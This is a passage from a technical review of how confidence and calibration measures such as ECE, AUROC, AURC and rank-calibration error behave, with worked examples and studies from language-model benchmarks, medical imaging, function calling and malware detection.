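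Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this to confidence that varies. Suppose models A and B have the same distribution of confidence on right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same distribution on wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. If both are overconfident in every bin,

$$\mathrm{ECE}_A - \mathrm{ECE}_B = (a_B - a_A)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

With means of 0.95 and 0.85, a lead of 30 percentage points in accuracy lowers ECE by 0.27.

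The more accurate model has the advantage only because both models are overconfident. If confidence stayed at 0.60, raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 would raise ECE from 0.10 to 0.30. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical models that read images and text, found that higher accuracy usually went with lower calibration error, but that the relationship often reversed for models trained with one calibration penalty.

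Language models are often overconfident, so the correlation between accuracy and ECE is usually negative. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports correlations from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini and attributes them to overconfidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also reports a negative correlation and interprets it as a sign that better calibration comes mainly from higher accuracy. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because stronger models may also be better at judging their answers.

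### Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation

Yang and colleagues proposed Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation to separate these explanations. They tested it on eight pairs of models. Three pairs compared a small model with a large one: Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and gpt-oss (20B and 120B). The other five compared the same model with more and less reasoning, using three sizes of Qwen3 and both sizes of gpt-oss.

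The questions came from FreshQA and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge, and from GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, which test reasoning. Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the correlation between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE was −0.670 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The interval is probably too narrow, because the same models and questions appear in more than one of the 40 points.

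The method compares each pair in three ways:

- **Instance-Aligned** keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Distribution-Aligned** keeps every answer but reweights the stronger model's answers until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's.
- **Candidate-Aligned** puts both models' answers to a question in one pool and has each model rate every answer in it.

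If the stronger model has accuracy $a_A$ and the weaker one $a_B$, the Distribution-Aligned weights are

$$w = \frac{a_B}{a_A} \ \text{for a right answer}, \qquad w = \frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A} \ \text{for a wrong one}$$

On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B was right 71.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41.4%. Each right answer from the larger model therefore gets a weight of 0.414/0.717 = 0.58, and each wrong one 0.586/0.283 = 2.07. For stated confidence, the ECEs were:

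| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-Aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-Aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-Aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model initially has the advantage, but it is clearly worse than the smaller one after reweighting and practically tied with it on the questions with shared outcomes. It still leads when both models rate the same pool of answers, but that is a different task, because half the ratings are of another model's answers.

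Some models keep their calibration advantage after reweighting. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B had a stated-confidence ECE of 0.285, compared with 0.573 for the 8B model. After reweighting, the ECEs were 0.402 and 0.577, respectively.

### How often the winner changed

For ECE, each cell below gives the share of 40 comparisons in which the apparent winner lost its lead. The shares follow from the rates that Yang and colleagues report separately for knowledge and reasoning questions.

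| Confidence score | Instance-Aligned | Distribution-Aligned | Candidate-Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 57.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| P(True) | 25% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 32.5% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

If the uncontrolled result were unrelated to the controlled one, the winner would change about half the time. So for stated confidence, the ordinary ECE did not help predict which model would win under the first two controls. Across all scores and controls, the winner changed in about 36% of comparisons between small and large models and 40% of those between more and less reasoning. Changes were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points, but gaps wider than that had no consistent further effect.

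The model with the lower ECE changed under at least one of the three controls in 86 of 120 cases (72%), but many of these changes involve small gaps that chance could reverse. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, the original gap and a controlled gap both differed clearly from zero, in opposite directions, in only 31 cases (26%). The 26% is a better guide than the 72% because each case had three chances to count toward the 72%.

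The published tables also contain irregularities. For gpt-oss 20B against 120B, the controlled figures repeat those from the comparisons of high and low reasoning effort. On FreshQA, reweighting therefore brought the 20B model to 35.8% accuracy and the 120B model to 46.3%, so their accuracies still differed. In several other entries, reweighting left both the Brier score and ECE unchanged, although it should have lowered accuracy by more than 15 points. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but the worked example above doesn't depend on these entries.

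The pattern also appeared with graded answers. Yang and colleagues scored instruction-following by the share of constraints met and programs by the share of tests passed. Qwen2.5-72B had the lower ECE on both tasks before matching, but Qwen2.5-7B did after either kind of matching they tried.

### What the control removes

Instance-Aligned comparison drops exactly the questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. In the TriviaQA example, 1,003 of 1,500 questions remain. The two accuracies imply that the larger model alone was right on about 476 of the dropped questions and the smaller model alone on about 21. The comparison therefore discards 44% of the larger model's right answers and 54% of the smaller model's wrong ones. If the smaller model was confidently wrong on those 476 questions, its ECE no longer reflects those errors.

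Distribution-Aligned comparison keeps every answer, but its result can depend heavily on a few of them. On LiveBench, gpt-oss-120B answered 93% of 200 questions correctly with high effort and 69% with low effort. Weighting the high-effort answers to match the low-effort accuracy gives each of the 14 wrong ones a weight of 4.4, so together they make up 31% of the total weight.

A more basic problem is that the weights assume that, in a less accurate version of a model, confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong answers would each stay the same. But a good confidence score would fall as the questions got harder.

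Suppose model A always gives 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, while model B always gives 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting A to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.30, so B wins. Reweighting B to 90% instead gives B the same ECE and reverses the result. Yang and colleagues match to the lower accuracy, which penalises high confidence, and stronger models tend to be more confident. This choice may explain some of the changes in which model wins. A reasonable safeguard would be to run the comparison at both accuracies and trust the result only if the same model wins both times. Yang and colleagues instead recommend Distribution-Aligned as the default, with Instance-Aligned as a check.

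Someone who uses a single model has little reason to control for accuracy. If every answer comes with a confidence of 0.95, the user expects 95 out of 100 answers to be right. If only 60 are right, the relevant error for that user is 0.35, whether the fault lies in the model's knowledge or its confidence.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* offers a measure closer to such a user's needs: the share of questions a model can answer in an African language, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its own error rate in English. On AfriMMLU the share was 7.6%. Ranking the same answers perfectly would have raised it to 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Platt scaling reduced ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share.

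### Which measures depend on accuracy

Two hypothetical models differ only in how often they are right. Both give a confidence of 0.95 to 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, and 0.65 to the rest.

| Measure | 50% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| AURC | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Excess AURC | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.63 | 0.57 |
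| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| RCE, by the definition | 0 | 0 |

AURC improves with accuracy, so two classifiers can have the same AURC even when one orders its predictions much better than the other. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that an AURC of 0.05 can mean an ideal ordering for one classifier and a random ordering for another with a 5% error rate.

Excess AURC, which *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) proposed, only partly solves this. In an example from *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), two classifiers with equal ranking ability have excesses of 0.318 and 0.178. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* therefore divides the excess by that of a random ordering:

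$$\mathrm{NAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{(1-a) - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

An ideal ordering then scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the model's accuracy. Scores between 0 and 1 still depend somewhat on accuracy, as the values of 0.63 and 0.57 in the table show.

### AUROC in real models

Huang and colleagues list AUROC among the measures that depend on a model's performance, but the share of correct answers doesn't by itself affect it. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* confirmed this by randomly discarding correct English answers until accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages. The gap in AUROC, 0.82 in English against 0.60 in the African languages, hardly changed.

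Real models, though, gain accuracy on particular questions rather than at random, and this changes which mistakes are left to detect. Across 287 combinations of model and language, AUROC rose by about 0.06 for every ten points of accuracy. Confidence ranked answers poorly on hard questions even in English, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Keeping only enough hard English questions to match the accuracy in African languages therefore almost closed the AUROC gap.

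That result does not show that the models' confidence is equally good in both settings, because between 54% and 91% of the gap remained when the study compared questions of equal English difficulty. Accuracy was still lower in the African languages at nearly every level of difficulty, so the remaining gap could come from less reliable confidence, harder questions or both. The study sensibly recommends reporting the raw gap alongside one adjusted for difficulty.

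*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) takes the stricter view that nobody should compare AUROCs across models, because each model makes different mistakes and detecting them is therefore a different problem. This is too strict for someone choosing between two systems, who will have to deal with the mistakes of whichever one they choose. But the objection is fair when someone wants to attribute a difference in AUROC to the confidence score.

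Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with people, and signal detection theory explains it for choices between two options. The theory treats each choice as based on noisy evidence, and $d'$ is the distance between the two options' average evidence, in standard deviations. The same evidence limits how well confidence can separate right choices from wrong ones. With $d' = 1$, an unbiased chooser is right 69% of the time, and the best possible AUROC for their confidence is 0.66. With $d' = 2$, the figures are 84% and 0.80.

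The usual correction is to divide meta-$d'$ by the actual $d'$. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the available evidence. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examined 17 measures and found that all the traditional ones depend strongly on task performance, while ratios of this kind depend on it only weakly.

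Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with $d'$. Mistral's ratio on the speech-or-writing task was higher than DeepSeek's on the positive-or-negative task, but its AUROC was lower. When the models did the same task, AUROC and the ratio broadly agreed, so AUROC is most likely to mislead in comparisons across tasks.

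The ratio needs a choice between two options, which free-text questions don't offer. For these, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the fraction of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes. On trivia, the least accurate of four small models had the most informative confidence scores, and the most accurate had the least informative. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and informativeness, but its automatic scorer had marked 53% of one model's right answers as wrong, and 26% of another's. With better labels, the rank correlation weakened to −0.80, and on Natural Questions it was zero. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but AUROC ranked them in the same order as the uncertainty measure did, which shows that AUROC doesn't always rise with accuracy.

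Cacioli also found that the model with the more informative confidence can still be the worse choice. The base version of Llama 3 8B gained more accuracy than Gemma 2 9B when each model answered only the half of the trivia questions it was most confident about, but it still made more mistakes. Its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, while Gemma's rose from 62.7% to 80.1%.

### RCE when nearly every answer is right

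By definition, RCE does not depend on the level of accuracy as long as accuracy falls as uncertainty rises. This holds less well in a finite sample, because a very accurate model gives few errors for ordering the bins.

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 answers from each of two models, in 20 bins of 100. The weaker model's error rate climbs steadily from 20% among its most certain answers to 60% among its least certain. The stronger model's error rate climbs from 1% to 3%. Both have a true RCE of 0. But the stronger model makes only about one error in its best bin and three in its worst, so by chance the best bin will have more errors than the worst about 9% of the time, and neighbouring bins will be in almost random order. Under a normal approximation, the average estimated RCE is near 0.1 for the weaker model and near 0.3 for the stronger one, which is not far below the 0.35 expected from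 a useless score. The evaluator would need roughly 30 times as many answers from the stronger model to order its bins as reliably as the weaker model's.

Experiments have not yet shown how much this matters in practice. Huang and colleagues varied the model, the questions, the temperature and the grading, but none of those changes isolates accuracy. A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could take one model's graded answers, discard wrong ones at random to raise accuracy in steps, and recalculate RCE at each step, keeping the sample size and number of bins fixed. AUROC should stay level, so any steady rise in RCE would come from the estimate rather than from the confidence score.

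## Studies in medicine

A hospital department with limited staff may only need a confidence score to decide which cases to check first, and a measure based only on ranking can help with that. It can't help a doctor deciding on a biopsy, who needs to know how likely cancer is.

### A triage example

Suppose a model has called 1,000 scans normal and given each one a risk that it missed something. Later checks show how many it did miss:

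| Scans | Stated risk of a miss | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 5 (1%) |
| 300 | 1% | 12 (4%) |
| 100 | 2% | 10 (10%) |
| 100 | 4% | 30 (30%) |

The groups are in the right order, so the rank-calibration error (RCE) is 0. If a doctor has time to check 100 scans, a tenth of the total, the 100 that the model is least certain about contain 30 of the 57 misses, whereas a random 100 would contain about six. The stated risks are far too low, but this doesn't matter because the clinic uses only their order.

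Suppose the clinic instead has a doctor check every scan with a risk of at least 5%. No stated risk is that high, so nobody checks anything and all 57 misses remain. With the true risks, the same rule would send 200 scans to a doctor and leave only 17 misses among the other 800. ECE is only 0.046 despite this failure, because most scans have a low risk and a small error.

A perfectly ordered score can also be of little use, like Score B in the earlier five-bin example. If the true risks in the four groups were 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%, the least certain tenth would contain only 8 of 58 misses.

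Absolute thresholds are common in practice. BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast images, recommends a biopsy when the probability of cancer is 2% or more, according to *Evaluation of AI diagnostic systems for breast ultrasound*.

*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 19,513 sentences from radiology reports, 44.7% of which contained an error. In the 12,377 sentences that Jev rated safest, the average stated risk of an error was 0.4%, but 16.7% contained one. Someone who skipped every sentence with a stated risk below 5% would have skipped nearly all of these 12,377 sentences. Recalibration on labelled reports left AUROC almost unchanged, as expected.

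### RCE on machine-written X-ray reports

The main medical test of RCE is in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, which appeared in December 2024 and then in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. It tested two models that write reports from chest X-rays, RaDialog and CheXpertPlus_mimiccxr, on the public MIMIC-CXR collection.

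For each image, the model wrote one main report and ten further samples. The researchers compared the main report with each sample using GREEN, an automatic grader for radiology reports:

$$\mathrm{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{errors}}$$

The errors include false findings, missing findings and findings in the wrong place. The uncertainty of the main report is one minus its average GREEN score against the ten samples. To judge correctness, the researchers graded the main report against the radiologist's own report, once with GREEN and once with RadCliQ, which combines overlap in words and in clinical terms. They calculated RCE with 20 bins:

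| Model and uncertainty measure | RCE, GREEN grades | RCE, RadCliQ grades | Correlation with GREEN | Correlation with RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaDialog, GREEN consistency | 0.015 | 0.020 | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| RaDialog, entropy | 0.045 | 0.090 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| RaDialog, entropy adjusted for length | 0.045 | 0.145 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| RaDialog, word similarity of samples | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
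| CheXpertPlus, GREEN consistency | 0.020 | 0.025 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| CheXpertPlus, word similarity of samples | 0.030 | 0.030 | −0.35 | −0.33 |

(A correlation closer to −1 is better, because quality should fall as uncertainty rises.)

GREEN consistency has the lowest RCE throughout. All the values are well below the 0.35 that a useless score would average, so every measure ranked the reports in a broadly sensible order. The differences between measures are less certain, and the paper gives no margins of error. Swapping two neighbouring bins adds about 0.005 to RCE, so 0.015 corresponds to three such swaps and 0.045 to nine.

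Using GREEN to measure both uncertainty and correctness may also favour GREEN consistency, because any bias in GREEN affects both measurements. For RaDialog, GREEN consistency's lead over word similarity in correlation shrinks from 0.14 with GREEN grades to 0.04 with RadCliQ grades. It still has the lowest RCE under RadCliQ, so shared bias probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Withholding the most uncertain 20% of reports raised the average GREEN score by 10% for RaDialog and 9.2% for the other model. The average before withholding was 0.294, so a 10% rise brings it to about 0.32 and implies that the withheld reports averaged about 0.18. A score of 0.32 means about two errors for every matched finding. Although the uncertainty measure had an almost perfect RCE, the remaining reports were still too inaccurate to use without review.

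The researchers also scored individual sentences by checking how many of their clinical terms appeared in the sampled reports. For RaDialog, the most uncertain sentence in a report was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time. The least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time, partly because the model repeated some false statements in most samples. The 82.9% is somewhat inflated because the researchers gave any sentence in which the software found no clinical terms both the highest uncertainty and the lowest accuracy, which automatically counted as a success.

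Deleting uncertain sentences (13% of the total) raised the share of clinical terms that matched the radiologist's report from 0.215 to 0.229, compared with 0.217 after random deletion. But it also removed correct findings, and the reports' GREEN score fell slightly, from 0.294 to 0.288. Flagging these sentences for a radiologist therefore seems better than deleting them.

The measure worked worst on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which is an urgent condition. The correlation between uncertainty and GREEN was only −0.08 for X-rays with pneumothorax, compared with −0.68 for those with no finding. The researchers suggest that the model saw too few cases in training, where about 1% of examples were positive. A low overall RCE can hide this kind of failure because rare conditions have little effect on the bin averages.

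The reference reports are another source of error. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) points out that radiologists record findings selectively and often incompletely. If a model correctly describes a finding the radiologist left out, the grader counts it as a mistake.

### Diagnosis and treatment questions

Other clinical studies have measured discrimination and calibration separately, without RCE. In one 2024 study, physicians graded open-ended answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 to about 720 questions, roughly 430 on diagnosis and 290 on treatment. Agreement among 15 sampled answers generally ranked answers better than token probability or stated confidence did.

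Measuring agreement by comparing numerical representations of the answers gave the best AUROC (0.68 to 0.79), but the scores were poorly calibrated because nearly all of them lay between 0.8 and 1. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave a slightly lower AUROC (0.66 to 0.74) but much better calibration. A clinic could recalibrate the first score if it had enough checked cases, but would otherwise do better with the second. Nearly all the scores worked less well for treatment than for diagnosis, perhaps because several treatments can be partly right.

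Models of that generation did much worse when asked for the probability of a disease. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two of them the records of 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. The AUROC for separating patients with a disease from those without it averaged 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated probabilities.

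The token probabilities were all between 0.323 and 0.337. Because 43% of the patients had sepsis, this nearly constant score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.07 for sepsis, better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier that ranked patients far more accurately. For heart failure, which 11% of patients had, its ECE was at least 0.21.

### Ultrasound cases and newer models

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website. Each model answered every case 20 times. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got about 74% right, compared with a median of 59% for the website's users, who were mainly radiologists and trainees.

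The researchers proposed the Top Weighted Score, which multiplies the share of samples that gave each answer by their average stated confidence and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 samples choose answer A with an average confidence of 80%, A gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

| Model | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, majority share | AUROC, Top Weighted Score | ECE, first stated confidence | ECE, majority share | ECE, Top Weighted Score |
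|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

The Top Weighted Score had the best AUROC for three of the four models, while the first stated confidence did better for Claude. With only 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.1, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Han and colleagues also designed the score after seeing the data, and they call for a test on other cases.

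The score is better calibrated because it multiplies two numbers below 1, which always gives a smaller number and so lowers confidence for every answer. That helps any overconfident model, even if the score doesn't rank the model's answers any better. Repeated sampling is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per case to produce 20 answers, compared with 71 seconds for one. Ten answers gave fairly stable results.

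In a larger test, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties (*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*). The ECE of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but only the fifth-best ECE. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

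The lowest of these values may be mostly noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.05 if its answers fell evenly into four bins. Noise alone is unlikely to explain 0.141, so a model's calibration in one specialty is a poor guide to its calibration in another. The study did not control for the difficulty of the questions.

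Calibration measures can also rank the same models differently. On cases of oral blistering disease, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* reports a better Brier score for Claude (0.047 against 0.056) but a much better ECE for Gemini (0.083 against 0.251).

Some stated confidence scores hardly vary. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same confidence score, 90, for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays, which leaves almost no differences in confidence for ranking measures to use.

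GPT-4o's AUROC was also at chance in that study, but the scoring method may have caused this. The model usually gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if it were stating the probability of a fracture. The researchers treated each number as confidence in the answer and subtracted it from 1 for every "no". A "yes" at 90 and a "no" at 10 therefore both became 0.9, which removed the difference between them.

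### How the patients change the ranking

A score can rank answers correctly for one group of patients and backwards for another. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether each of 3,888 brain MRI slices showed a tumour or gross abnormality. The slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from healthy volunteers.

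One of the models, Gemma-4-12B, gave almost the same average confidence to right and wrong answers of the same kind, but was more confident when it said "tumour". Its published error rates imply these results:

| Answer | Average confidence | Right among glioma patients | Right among healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or abnormality | 0.97 | 83% | 0% |
| No abnormality | 0.905 | 44% | 100% |

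If each answer always had its average confidence, RCE would be 0 for the glioma patients and 0.50 for the volunteers. The model would behave the same way in both groups, but the more confident answer would be the better one only among the patients. An RCE measured at one hospital therefore may not apply at another with a different mix of patients.

Even among the glioma patients, no confidence threshold gave any of the eight models an error rate of 5% or less, even though Sabbaghziarani and colleagues searched for thresholds after seeing the results. At a 10% error rate, Gemma-4-12B could handle 24.4% of the slices and no other model could handle more than 2.5%. The labels may account for some of the errors, since they came from outlines of tumour and treatment effects drawn using several types of scan, and some of what was outlined may not be visible on a single slice.

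Results were much better in emergency diagnosis. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Decision2Care in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. The system orders tests and chooses a diagnosis using a model that returns a probability for each option. On 546 past admissions for 12 diseases, it was right 86.5% of the time. Accuracy was 98.5% in the 49.3% of cases where it was most confident, which implies about 75% in the rest.

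The confident group contained about 269 cases and four errors, so a simple 95% interval for its error rate is 0.4% to 3.8%. That is strong evidence of a low error rate for these patients, but many people who come to an emergency department have none of the 12 diseases. The researchers did test the system's predictions of death on patients from a second hospital, where AUROC was 0.81 for 555 patients with a blood clot in the lung and 0.77 for 78 with pneumonia.

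A Dutch breast-screening study shows how a hospital could use ranking and probability together. The system described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, which is not based on a language model, gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and a separate measure of certainty. If the system is certain, the probability determines whether the woman is recalled. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

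The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The system could read 38% of examinations alone, with almost the same cancer detection rate (6.6 against 6.7 per 1,000) and recall rate as two radiologists. Its AUROC for cancer was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it wasn't, so the certainty measure identified the examinations that the system read less reliably. Testing the thresholds on separate examinations gives better evidence than choosing and testing them on the same cases, though all the images came from one Dutch city.

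### What tests on past cases leave out

None of these studies observed how doctors act on the scores. The triage example assumed that a doctor who checks a scan will find whatever the model missed. But *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. Passing uncertain cases to a doctor may therefore help less than a risk-coverage curve suggests.

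Quiz questions and selected cases also tend to include enough information for an answer, but real records often don't. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that language models often stayed highly confident when the necessary clinical information was missing. Prompts that mentioned the uncertainty did little to help.

Testing at more hospitals would show whether a score's ranking and probabilities hold for other patients. The X-ray reports and the emergency admissions both came from the same Boston hospital, so agreement between those two studies is weak evidence about other places. A hospital could test the score on its own patients, at no risk to them, by first running the system without showing its output to doctors.

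Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show that a prediction model can keep good discrimination or calibration after it goes into use and still harm patients through a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly even with treatment, and doctors stop treating them. The patients then do badly, so the predictions look accurate, although treatment might have saved some of them. Only comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model could reveal this harm.

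## Studies in software, security, mapping and numerical prediction

Medical studies mostly assess whether a diagnosis or report is right. Other fields use confidence for different decisions, such as whether to let a program run a command or how wide a margin to put around a predicted number. Studies in five such settings used different measures, and none relied on RCE.

### Function calls by language models

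In function calling, a language model receives a request and a list of functions, and writes a call that a program runs. A wrong call can transfer money or delete data, possibly irreversibly, so the system needs an estimate of how reliable the call is before running it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tests uncertainty measures on eight models with up to 12 billion parameters, using requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. A program labels each call as correct or incorrect by splitting it into its function, arguments and values and comparing them with a reference answer, so the labels don't depend on a judging model.

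They chose AUROC because the system only has to run the call or abstain, which depends on how well the score separates right calls from wrong ones. AUROC also allowed them to include entropy measures, which aren't probabilities. They tested four kinds of request, which vary in whether the model must choose between functions and whether it must make several calls. These are the average AUROCs over the eight models:

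| Score | Average of the four kinds, tested separately | All four together | All four plus requests no function can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the call | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood averaged per token | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length of the call | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

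Likelihood did best, although it needs only one answer and semantic entropy needs ten. Function calls leave a model little freedom in wording. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, and samples formed fewer groups (3.4 against 6.4). In one wrong call, Qwen2.5-7B added an argument that the function doesn't have. All the samples meant the same thing, so semantic entropy did not detect the error, but the token probabilities were slightly lower for the extra argument. But with a higher sampling temperature or 30 samples, an improved version of semantic entropy did as well as likelihood on requests that the functions could meet.

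Testing all the requests together matters because a deployed system would probably use one threshold for all of them. A score can rank calls well within each kind of request and still do badly on the mixture if its typical values differ between kinds. Likelihood did no worse on the mixture, but averaging it per token lowered AUROC by 0.03, probably because averaging removes information about length. Length barely predicts mistakes within one kind of request, but requests that need several calls produce longer answers and seem to cause more mistakes. Likelihood reflects more than length, though, because its AUROC did not fall when the researchers added the impossible requests, while the AUROC of length fell to chance.

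The score with the best ranking was not the best calibrated. Across the four kinds, a smoothed version of ECE was 0.147 for likelihood and 0.075 for the least likely token. Ye and colleagues treat calibration as secondary because a later correction can fix it without changing the ranking.

A good AUROC doesn't mean that the calls a system still makes after abstaining are safe, because AUROC counts letting a wrong call through and holding back a right one equally. On requests that required both choosing functions and making several calls, abstaining on the least certain 30% raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 calls, the system would stop about 11 of the 21 wrong ones, but it would also hold back about 19 right ones, and 14% of the calls that still went through would be wrong. That may be acceptable for playing music, but not for bank transfers.

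### Malware detection under drift

Malware detectors face drift, the change in both malicious and harmless apps over time. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) compared 16 combinations of detector and confidence score on Android apps from 30 consecutive months. The detectors could learn from 400 newly labelled apps each month. Analysts can review only a small share of new apps, so the confidence score determines which ones go unchecked.

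The main ranking measure was excess AURC. The researchers chose it because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which pass almost any threshold and so rarely reach an analyst. AUGRC ranked the scores similarly (rank correlation 0.91).

DRMD had the highest F1, 43.5%, where F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But DeepDrebin, a neural network with an F1 of 38.5%, ranked its predictions best by confidence, as measured by excess AURC. Among the 1% of predictions that DRMD was most confident about, 13.0% were wrong, compared with only 5.5% of the most confident 10% and a lower rate than 13.0% across all its predictions. RCE with 20 bins could miss this problem because it would average that top 1% with the next 4%.

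None of the scores identified most of the errors. The 400 apps ranked least certain each month contained between 17% and 31% of them, compared with 11.7% for a random selection.

Abstaining lowered F1 among the accepted apps for nine of the 16 combinations, even though their rankings were better than chance. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector catches 50 of them and raises 30 false alarms. It then abstains on 60 apps: 30 correct detections, 15 false alarms and 15 missed malicious apps. The error rate falls from 8.0% to 5.3%, but F1 also falls, from 0.56 to 0.44, because only 20 correct detections remain among the accepted apps.

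This effect can reverse the choice between two scores. For the HCC detector, softmax confidence had a better excess AURC than an alternative score based on similarity to known apps, for the same predictions. But after abstention, F1 was 25.8% with softmax confidence and 43.2% with the alternative. The difference in F1 matters if the system acts only on accepted predictions. If analysts review the rejected apps, they can still catch the malware among them, which F1 on the accepted apps doesn't include.

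The rankings also got worse with time. AUROC trended downward for 13 of the 16 combinations, and for HCC's alternative score it fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six. F1 doesn't always reveal this decline. On another dataset, AndroZoo, with only 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by about 1.8 points a month while its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. One possible reason is that the detector had stopped making the mistakes that were easiest to recognise.

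### Shadow detection in a new city

Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026), in *ShadowTransfer*, studied networks that mark shadows in aerial photographs to help estimate solar power and urban heat. They trained each network on two of three US cities (Chicago, Miami and Phoenix), tested it on the third, and compared it with a network trained on the third.

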